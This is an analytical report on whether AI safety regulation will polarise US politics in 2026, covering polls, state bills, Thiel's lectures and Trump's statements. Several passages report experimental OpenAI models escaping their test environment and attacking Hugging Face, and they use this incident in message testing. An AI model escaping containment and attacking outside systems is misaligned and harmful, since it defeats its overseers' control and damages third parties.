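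Given this objection, the forecast of inherited hostility applies only in countries where climate and vaccines already divide people along the same lines. AI could still become a party issue elsewhere. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, describes AI's effect on work as a new source of party conflict, with some parties calling for restrictions and others for investment. But the study concerns jobs rather than safety tests, and parties can disagree about jobs without their voters hating each other.

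A more serious problem is that anger at companies can itself become partisan. *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* examined about 280,000 fundraising emails that American candidates had sent since 2017. Attacks on billionaires had become a major theme in Democratic emails, and attacks on AI were starting to become one too. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and big technology companies over lost jobs, while Republicans defend their coalition by pointing to growth and new manual work.

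Journalists saw signs of this in the autumn of 2026. On 10 September, Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, still described the role of standing up to big technology companies as "unclaimed" by either party. Seven weeks later, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported that Democrats were making anxiety about AI a campaign theme for the next presidential election. These reports describe politicians' plans, and voters may not follow. But if Democrats succeed in tying the companies to the Republican Party, people will start to take criticism of an AI company as a sign that the speaker is a Democrat.

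Anger at companies may also do little for safety rules. A voter who hates AI companies might want to ban data centres without caring whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Leicht warns that anti-corporate feeling could take over a popular safety movement and replace its demands with others that are easier to explain. Such feeling could also put off potential supporters. In 2025 campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One signatory then received an email with the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", and worried that it would alienate sympathetic employees of those companies.

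### The case that the measure matters

That worry appeared in a discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* by the physicist Max Tegmark, who promoted the statement. Tegmark contrasts people who want to build superintelligence safely before someone worse does with people who want to stop the race. He says the second group tends to favour binding standards like those the US Food and Drug Administration sets for medicines. One commenter suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a better model.

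The Food and Drug Administration is a US government agency that regulates what companies may sell in the country, while the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into the nuclear facilities of its member states. So a voter could want an AI agency like the first and be appalled by one like the second.

Republicans and Democrats already agree on some domestic rules. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties favour a federal AI agency and required tests for AI programs that make critical decisions, based on surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Republican and a Democrat present a joint draft law and argue that the rules will last only if both parties write them.

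A treaty could provoke objections that such a law would not. It might let foreign inspectors into American data centres and limit what Congress could decide later. People who already believe that global elites use climate policy and vaccines to control them could easily believe the same about AI. The commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* who mentioned Reform UK suggests, based on the example of environmentalism, that AI safety may split people into nationalists and internationalists.

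Campaigners might be able to avoid a fight over treaties. In the discussion of Tegmark's post, one supporter of the 2025 statement argued that the statement did not necessarily require binding international law, and pointed to the 1975 moratorium on some genetic engineering research. Scientists agreed to that pause without a government order. But they were a fairly small professional group, and AI companies have far more money at stake, so a voluntary AI pause would probably be harder to arrange and maintain.

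The forecast assumes that domestic rules will seem harmless to people who care about national independence. The pandemic gives some reason to doubt this, because most of the rules people fought over, such as mask mandates, were domestic. A defender of the forecast can answer that mask rules told individuals what to do, whereas an AI testing rule restricts companies. This is a real difference, but it would shrink if a rule took away an AI system that millions of people used every day.

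Rivalry with China is a bigger difficulty. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which Americans widely recognised serious risks from advanced AI. Many, particularly Trump voters, also gave priority to staying ahead of other countries. Respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. A strict domestic law can therefore set off a nationalist argument even if it involves no foreign inspectors. Some people who oppose the US slowing down alone might prefer a treaty if it also bound China and they trusted the inspections.

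Proposed treaties also tend to be stricter than proposed domestic laws. A typical domestic law would require companies to test their models, while a typical treaty would require countries to stop building some of them. If the treaty divides people more, they may be objecting to the ban rather than to foreign involvement. Jacobson and colleagues found that American legislators agreed less on stricter tools, with no treaty involved. A fair test would describe the same limit on computing power to everyone, telling half that Congress would impose it and the other half that a treaty would.

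### Where the forecasts part

The forecasts give different answers on five points that surveys, political events and online discussion can help to settle.

| Point of difference | Inherited hostility | Lasting cross-party support | Depends on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main populist target | Regulators, experts and global bodies | AI companies | Companies in domestic debates, global bodies in treaty debates |
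| Party leaders | Take opposed sides on AI rules in general | Disagree within each party | Take opposed sides mainly on treaties |
| Partisan gaps | Grow on most measures | Stay small | Grow on treaties, stay small on domestic tests |
| Treaties compared with domestic rules | Both divide the parties | Neither divides them much | Treaties divide them more, even when equally strict |
| Online hostility | Follows party and rises when posts mention vaccines or climate | Falls on companies, from people in both parties | Follows party mainly when posts concern treaties or global bodies |

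Leaders' positions should give the earliest warning of polarisation, as they did on COVID-19. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) describes a capital divided between those who want unrestrained AI development and those who want to slow it, with Trump firmly in favour of speed. A president's position is a strong cue, but it may not divide the public along party lines if prominent members of the president's own party openly disagree.

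A growing partisan gap is harder to interpret. Suppose support for testing rises from 80 to 90 per cent among Democrats and stays at 70 per cent among Republicans. The gap has doubled, but Republican support has not fallen. The gap could also grow because Democrats have made anger at AI companies a party theme, which would have little to do with vaccines or climate.

Looking at whom populists attack helps to separate these explanations. If opponents of AI rules talk about the World Health Organization, climate "hoaxes" and control by global elites, the hostility from COVID-19 and climate debate has probably spread to AI. If the angriest people are Democrats attacking AI billionaires and the Republicans they accuse of protecting those billionaires, AI debate may become just as bitter, but the bitterness will have a different origin. A forecast of rudeness based on the COVID-19 and climate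 finding would then be correct for the wrong reason, and the finding would be a poor guide to which rules people will accept.

Only the last row of the table concerns hostility itself. To test it, researchers would need to compare AI posts from the same account and look at mentions of guns or immigration as well as vaccines and climate. Otherwise, they could mistake general partisan rudeness for hostility left over from the pandemic.

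## How politicians and populist movements are positioning themselves on AI safety

In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and compared them with warnings about climate change. Eight weeks later he told a television interviewer that he didn't mind guardrails. The forecast that hostility from the COVID-19 and climate debates will spread to AI rules depends on party leaders taking opposed sides on those rules, and on populists blaming regulators and global bodies. Some prominent Americans have acted in line with that forecast. Others, on the left and the right, have attacked the AI companies instead. In the autumn of 2026 most Republican voters still put safety ahead of innovation.

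### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

State legislators were writing AI laws before national leaders had taken clear positions, so their behaviour provides a baseline. Jacobson and colleagues identified four triggers, one of which is the policy area a bill falls under. Because AI has no established policy area, a bill's sponsor can choose one, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor can present a limit on facial recognition as a school privacy measure or as a restraint on the police, and will face different opponents in each case.

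In Idaho, another trigger decided the outcome: how the problem was defined. In 2019 legislators considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the software was racially biased, and a representative of defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement and argued only that people should be able to see inside the "black box". The legislature passed that version unanimously.

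The agreement's drawback was that nobody now had to show that the software was fair. Campaigners for AI safety may face a similar choice between a law that makes developers publish their test results and one that makes them prove a model is safe before release. A trade group for bail insurers also played a central part in drafting Idaho's bill, because the software threatened its members' income.

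Colorado passed an AI law in 2021 on a party-line vote and another in 2022 that split Republicans. The 2021 bill covered how insurers use AI to set prices. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The 2022 bill restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and was stricter in some ways because it paused new purchases. Six academics supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

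These cases suggest that AI companies' lobbying could matter as much as the content of a safety bill. By 2026 the companies had experience lobbying legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues also doubt that the early agreement was very deep. Republicans may have accepted light rules to avoid heavier ones, and Democrats as a first step towards them.

Their survey of legislators supports that reading. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans regarded AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, against 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred something lighter. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did, while Democrats ranked intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations higher. These legislators therefore already disagreed about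 international bodies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The gap between the parties also depended very much on the policy area. Half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. For self-driving vehicles, the figures were 28 and 31 per cent.

The few legislators who responded may have been unusually interested in AI, and they included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap between the parties has to reach about 17 points to be statistically significant, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that they agree. The case studies are also limited to bills that became law, none of which dealt with catastrophic risks.

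A larger survey of local officials gives stronger evidence of agreement. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, halving the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. Between the two waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became front-page news.

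This fits poorly with the argument that issues split by party once the public notices them. Some of the narrowing occurred because Democrats started high and had less room to rise, but a 25-point rise among Republicans is still large. In 2023, though, Republican officials had not yet heard a Republican president call the danger a hoax. Hatz and colleagues also found that officials from the two parties had similar expectations about AI's effects and differed more over policy, much as the state legislators did.

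### Linking AI safety to climate and world government

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, has made the most elaborate attempt to link AI safety with climate policy. He was an early supporter of Trump and financed J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure whose rise marks the start of the end times in Christian prophecy.

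The libertarian magazine Reason obtained recordings of Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist. Its article *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that Thiel said this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who he said want a world government to halt science: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who campaigns against building superintelligence; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on its dangers; and Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner.

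Thiel developed the idea in print with Sam Wolfe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes their second essay for First Things, a conservative religious journal. In the essay, the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. Climate activists and AI safety researchers unknowingly help him by building the treaties and regulatory bodies he will need. Lichtenberg points out that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. He adds that the theory closes off debate, because nobody can discuss carbon price design in good faith with someone they consider an agent of the Antichrist.

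This is anti-internationalist populism in religious form, and it supplies the common enemy needed for hostility to spread between climate and AI policy. Someone who accepts it has the same reason to reject a climate agreement and an AI treaty, and to distrust supporters of either. As reported by Reason and Lichtenberg, the lectures connect AI with climate but don't mention vaccines or lockdowns.

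The idea may not have spread far. Leaked recordings made the lectures national news in October 2025, but a theological essay is unlikely to reach the average voter. The argument could also divide the right. Lichtenberg cites reports that Thiel has extended it to Pope Leo XIV because the pope is open to regulating AI. Conservative Catholics who hear this may well side with the pope.

### Trump's statements from September to November

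President Trump, who reaches far more people than Thiel, opposed a slowdown in AI development but did not object to some guardrails, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September 2026. Two recent events had given him reason to speak about AI. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that stores code. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

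On Monday Trump sounded quite different. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes posts in which he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He suggested that the people calling for limits had also warned about climate change. Agence France-Presse counted six posts that day. In one, which appears in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called the AI scare "even wilder" than the Russia hoax and the "Global Warming Scam".

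President Trump's posts told his supporters that fear of AI belonged with fear of climate change, but climate was only one item on a long list. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put AI warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and that he has also used the word "hoax" for the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living. These subjects have little in common except that Trump felt attacked over them. The posts are therefore at least as consistent with general partisan hostility as with a specific link between AI and climate.

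His targets were mainly domestic. He accused Democrats of spreading panic, mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel", and called opponents of AI and data centres traitors. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Such language portrays people who worry about AI as disloyal or as working for the other party, which encourages supporters to dislike them as well as disagree with them over policy.

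The midterm elections then went badly for the Republicans. Trump discussed the losses in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he also said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, provided that the rules did not put the United States far behind China. These remarks are close to what he had said on 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, although they look like a reversal of those posts.

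Eleven days after the interview, Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen. Reports differ on one word of the speech. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes him as opposing any form of "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) and Castillo and Kurtenbach's Associated Press story, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), have "globalist" instead of "robust".

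What Trump was rejecting depends on which word he used. If he said "robust", he had ruled out strong rules of any kind, less than two weeks after accepting guardrails, whereas if he said "globalist", he may have been rejecting only rules from international bodies, which would leave room for American ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, because it appears in both other accounts and suits an audience of foreign leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the speech in the same way and contrasts it with the Chinese president's call to keep AI under human control.

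Even so, the sentence's later rejection of "anything to control and stifle" the technology could cover a strict domestic law. Trump does accept some controls. Days before the speech, his Commerce Department announced that data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, would need a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers there.

Over these ten weeks Trump consistently opposed slowing down and gave priority to the race with China, but he was inconsistent about guardrails. Republican senators on either side of mandatory testing can quote him in support. During the pandemic, the parties' leaders gave their supporters clearer instructions, and the public divided within months. The instruction on treaties is clearer than the one on guardrails, especially if the "globalist" wording is right. This fits the forecast that the reaction will depend on the measure.

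### Republican opinion after the hoax posts

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, immediately after the posts, but does not name the polling organisation. Safety was the top priority in AI for 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats, while 18 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats chose innovation. With a few hundred respondents from each party, the 7-point gap on safety is within the margin of error.

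Partisan gaps were much larger on questions about Trump himself. Forty per cent of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| Approves of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 points |

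Republicans liked Trump more than they liked his AI policy. Forty-two per cent of them were unsure about the policy, and these undecided supporters could still follow a clear cue later. Only 28 per cent thought that his priority was safety, and most Republicans held a view of AI that they did not attribute to him.

Druckman and colleagues found that people who dislike the other party treated questions about the national response to COVID-19 as questions about Trump. If they came to treat questions about AI safety the same way, the partisan gap on safety would grow towards the gap on Trump's handling of AI. In mid-September the gap on safety was still much smaller.

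The poll cannot show whether the hoax posts changed anyone's mind. If 85 per cent of Republicans had put safety first on 13 September and the posts had lowered that share by 12 points, the result would have been the same 73 per cent. To detect an effect, the pollster would have needed to ask the same question before the posts, preferably of the same people. Many respondents may not have seen the posts within two days, and those who had could also have read about Amodei's essay, the attack on Hugging Face and the fall in share prices. That news might have pushed opinion the other way and hidden an effect.

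In a June poll, the AI Policy Institute, a group based in Washington, found that 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The smaller gap in September does not prove that the parties had moved closer together, because the June question was about a particular rule and the September one was about a general priority.

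Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives results on the same subject from before and after the posts. Of likely voters interviewed on 16, 17 and 20 September, 64 per cent said that the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 per cent in March. The 3-point rise is no larger than the poll's margin of error, and figures for all voters could hide opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats. Still, the results make it unlikely that the posts caused a general collapse in support.

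Rasmussen also reported that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI as an issue. This may be a sign of what political scientists call issue ownership, when voters come to associate a problem with one party. Neither party owned AI when the early state bills passed. If voters now see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians have less to gain from joining it. But the advantage might have little to do with AI, since voters may have preferred Democrats on most things that autumn. In the run-up to the midterms, Rasmussen also had Democrats ahead on national security and 8 points ahead in its election forecast.

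### Populists against the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's position on AI is a fairly pure form of anti-corporate populism. He objects to private ownership of the technology and the lack of democratic control over it. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres while the government arranged mandatory reviews of AI products. The bill would also transfer half of the largest American AI companies to public ownership through a state investment fund. Sanders said that the country could not let "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the technology, according to the Miami Herald.

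On the right, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, could still disagree with Sanders over policy tools. A populist Republican may share Sanders's anger at the industry's owners and be willing to require safety tests, but few Republicans would vote for public ownership of half the industry. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar division among state legislators, who agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about how much government action it required.

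Opposition to data centres may unite the coalition better than support for safety rules does. In June voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what may be the first permanent city ban on data centres through a ballot initiative, and a Gallup survey published in May found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed their construction in their own communities. A majority that large almost certainly includes many Republicans, so when Trump described a conspiracy against AI and data centres and called its members traitors, he was in effect insulting some of his own voters. People who oppose data centres may not support safety laws, however, since their common complaints are about noise, water and electricity.

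Views of AI companies have begun to divide by party. In May 2026 Axios published results from the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that Democrats had been friendlier than Republicans towards big technology companies for a decade, and that most AI companies had now shifted to the right.

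There is early evidence that people are sorting by party on AI, and this has little to do with COVID-19 or climate. Forty per cent of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans. Axios also suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassured his supporters. If the trend continues, anger at AI companies will become mainly Democratic, and the cross-party populism that defeated the moratorium will be harder to repeat.

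Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only 1 point and a better overall reputation than OpenAI. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance in the United States and for autonomous weapons. This public quarrel with the president had evidently not turned Republicans sharply against the company by May. Perhaps Republicans' growing trust in AI companies and their loyalty to Trump offset each other. The score measures a company's reputation, and a person may dislike OpenAI without disliking people who use or defend it.

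### Messengers and party endorsements

People who trust a company do not necessarily trust its chief executive's warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

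Conservatives were unmoved by Altman's warnings only a few months after Republicans had given his company the better score. They may have admired OpenAI's products while suspecting its chief executive of exaggerating. This was before Trump's posts, so he was attacking messengers whom many conservatives already doubted.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to both sides. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they responded better to specific measures, such as an emergency "kill switch", than to more regulation in general. This fits the pattern in Idaho, where a narrow requirement won votes that a broader one could not.

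The tests do not establish that changing the messenger made the difference, because Engagious also replaced an appeal to authority with an actual event and revised other parts of the script. It did not randomly assign people to the versions, and the summary gives no figures for the size of the groups or the change in their opinions. The results still hint that conservatives want evidence of harm more than testimony from executives.

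A randomised experiment on party endorsement would be more informative. Researchers could adapt Flores and colleagues' pandemic study to AI by describing the same testing rule to everyone and attributing it at random to Trump, Democratic leaders, both parties together or independent engineers. A second version could replace the rule with an equally strict treaty. Afterwards, the researchers could ask respondents how they would feel about a neighbour who took the opposite view, because the polls on AI priorities, party trust and company reputations did not measure dislike of fellow citizens.

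## What surveys show about domestic AI safety rules

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, regularly asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew surveyed 5,023 adults that month, all recruited through random sampling of home addresses, and counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

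Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats as far back as 2021, when only 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Three-quarters of the rise in Democratic concern since then came by 2023, while Joe Biden was president, so dislike of Trump's enthusiasm for AI can't explain most of it.

The national total was 52 per cent in 2023 and again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The total alone therefore did not show that the parties had drawn level.

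Democrats may since have become the more worried party. On 10 and 11 June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks. Democrats chose concern over excitement by 61 to 14 per cent, and Republicans by 52 to 23 per cent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In October 46 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans told Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that they were more anxious than hopeful about AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

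Neither question matches Pew's, and AIPI's sample had about 340 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a 9-point gap. But both results continue the trend in Pew's series.

### The gap depends on the question

The partisan gap over AI rules varied across polls from 2026. In one, support for regulation was 24 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, while in another, support for a particular kind of safety test was 9 points higher among Republicans.

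The 24-point gap comes from a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran between 17 February and 20 March. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. Navigator found a smaller gap in October, when 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

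In Vanderbilt University's Unity Poll, published on 5 March, Republicans were instead more likely than Democrats to favour regulating AI, by 61 per cent to 56 per cent, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). When AIPI asked about mandatory safety testing before release, 72 per cent of each party supported it.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
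|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AIPI, June, in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* | Supports a formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Prefers government-led to company-led standards | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
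| AI Policy Institute, June | Supports mandatory testing before release | 72% | 72% | None |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Supports a formal review before release | 64% | 66% | 2 points, Republicans higher |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, March | Favours regulating AI | 56% | 61% | 5 points, Republicans higher |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Supports national-security testing | 56% | 65% | 9 points, Republicans higher |

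Two rows give different figures for AIPI's June result on a formal review, almost certainly because they come from different questions. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, in the Star-Telegram, gives total support as 68 per cent, which matches an AIPI question in which voters chose between a formal review, like the one for new drugs, and a lighter approach. When AIPI simply asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review, total support was 65 per cent and the partisan gap disappeared.

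If that is right, the comparison with medicines and the lighter alternative raised support among Democrats but did not change it among Republicans. A newspaper could report a 12-point partisan divide or no divide from the same survey, depending on which result it used.

Questions about the government's record produce large partisan gaps partly because respondents are judging whoever is in office. Pew asked in 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. The second survey had 5,119 respondents, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these changes.

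Annenberg's respondents were therefore judging a government that Trump led. A Democrat who says it has done too little may want stricter testing, or may think that this administration does too little about most things. Druckman and colleagues found the same partisan tendency in judgements of the national response to COVID-19. Asking whether people support a testing rule gives partisans less to react to, since the question mentions no one's record.

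But Democrats also tend to like regulation more than Republicans do. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators while Biden was president, the parties differed by 29 points on formal regulation. Annenberg's gap probably reflects both this preference and which party holds the presidency. Asking the same question under a Democratic president would help to separate the two.

Which party is more supportive also depends on a rule's stated purpose. More Republicans than Democrats supported national-security testing, cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 against 65 per cent) and controls on exporting AI to adversaries (72 against 61). When AIPI asked who should lead on standards, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the government. Differences of 5 or 6 points in this survey may be due to chance, but the pattern fits each party's older commitments.

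### When pollsters call a gap agreement

In Annenberg's announcement, Shawn Patterson Jr., one of its analysts, says demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue" because majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little. He is right about the majorities, but the 24-point gap is larger than the one in the invented example at the start of this report.

Even with this gap, opinion on AI rules is only loosely related to party. If the parties are equal in size, 53 of every 130 people who say "too little" are Republicans, so guessing that such a person is a Democrat would be wrong 41 per cent of the time. Party is easier to guess for people who do not say "too little", because two in three of them are Republicans.

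Democrats and Republicans differed little on most of the safety measures AIPI tested, but its report's section heading, "Partisan differences are negligible", is too strong as a general statement. The report gives the widest partisan gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls, but it also contains a 14-point gap. When the only alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 63 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans preferred to ban the data centre.

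Majority support in both parties is also an easy standard to meet. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) covered 14 topics, including AI, immigration and abortion, and found 106 policies that majorities of both parties supported nationally. Americans can evidently agree on many specific policies even when their parties fight over the broader subject.

Annenberg's survey allows a better comparison because the same people answered questions about several issues. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump, worse, or about the same. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

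Partisans were more likely to see no difference between the two leaders on AI regulation than on immigration. On AI regulation, 22 per cent of Democrats and 22 per cent of Republicans said "about the same", compared with 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans on immigration.

These figures place AI below the most divisive issues, though not by much when a question names the leaders. The most important comparison here is with climate, and a fair test would ask the same people whether the government has done too little about each issue. Using gaps from separate climate polls would mix differences between the issues with differences in question wording, like the one that moved AIPI's result by 14 points.

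None of these questions measures hostility. The Harris question comes closest, but it is about two politicians. To measure affective polarization over AI, a pollster would have to ask supporters and opponents of a rule to rate each other on the feeling thermometer, then compare those ratings with their ratings of the parties.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Some safeguards appeal to large majorities in both parties. In AIPI's survey, 86 per cent of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. The question did not cover who would control the switch, what would trigger it or what it would cost. Legislators would have to settle these points in a bill, and they tend to divide over them.

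Poll questions can also include an argument for one side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, publicises a finding that 76 per cent of voters, and 71 per cent of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". This wording gives a reason for regulation but none against it, and leaves voters who doubt that the risks are large with no comfortable way to answer.

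AIPI tried to avoid this by offering two positions in most of its questions and attaching the strongest objection to each, but the two positions were not always equally appealing. In the question with the most lopsided result, 78 per cent chose mandatory standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. Few people would choose the second option after reading the first, because the first included guardrails against biological weapons and loss of human control, while the second placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

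In September, a Rasmussen Reports poll gave opponents of regulation a more attractive option. Respondents could say that the government needs to regulate AI or that it needs to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Regulation won by 64 to 26 per cent, even though the alternative was a slogan that many conservatives like. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. A majority favoured regulation or oversight in each of these questions, but its size depended largely on the wording.

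Poll results also depend on how easy it is to answer "don't know". In early June The Center Square, a news service, surveyed 2,585 registered voters and found that 45 per cent thought there was too little government regulation of AI. Annenberg had found 65 per cent on a similar question a few months earlier. In Annenberg's poll, 99 per cent of respondents gave one of the three answers other than "don't know", compared with 81 per cent in The Center Square's. Among those who did, 66 per cent in Annenberg's poll and 56 per cent in The Center Square's thought there was too little regulation. About half of the difference between the polls therefore comes from people whom Annenberg's format pushed into a choice.

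Support for regulation is tested hardest by questions that make people weigh it against something else they want. Slower progress alone does not seem to put them off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,202 adults surveyed from 24 to 27 September supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. In the same poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

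Competition with China is a more serious test of support for AI safety rules, because both adopting the rules and staying ahead of China can be presented as ways to keep people safe. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, but they did not have to rank the two aims.

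Scott Rasmussen's online survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43 per cent saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33 per cent chose strict regulation and 23 per cent were not sure.

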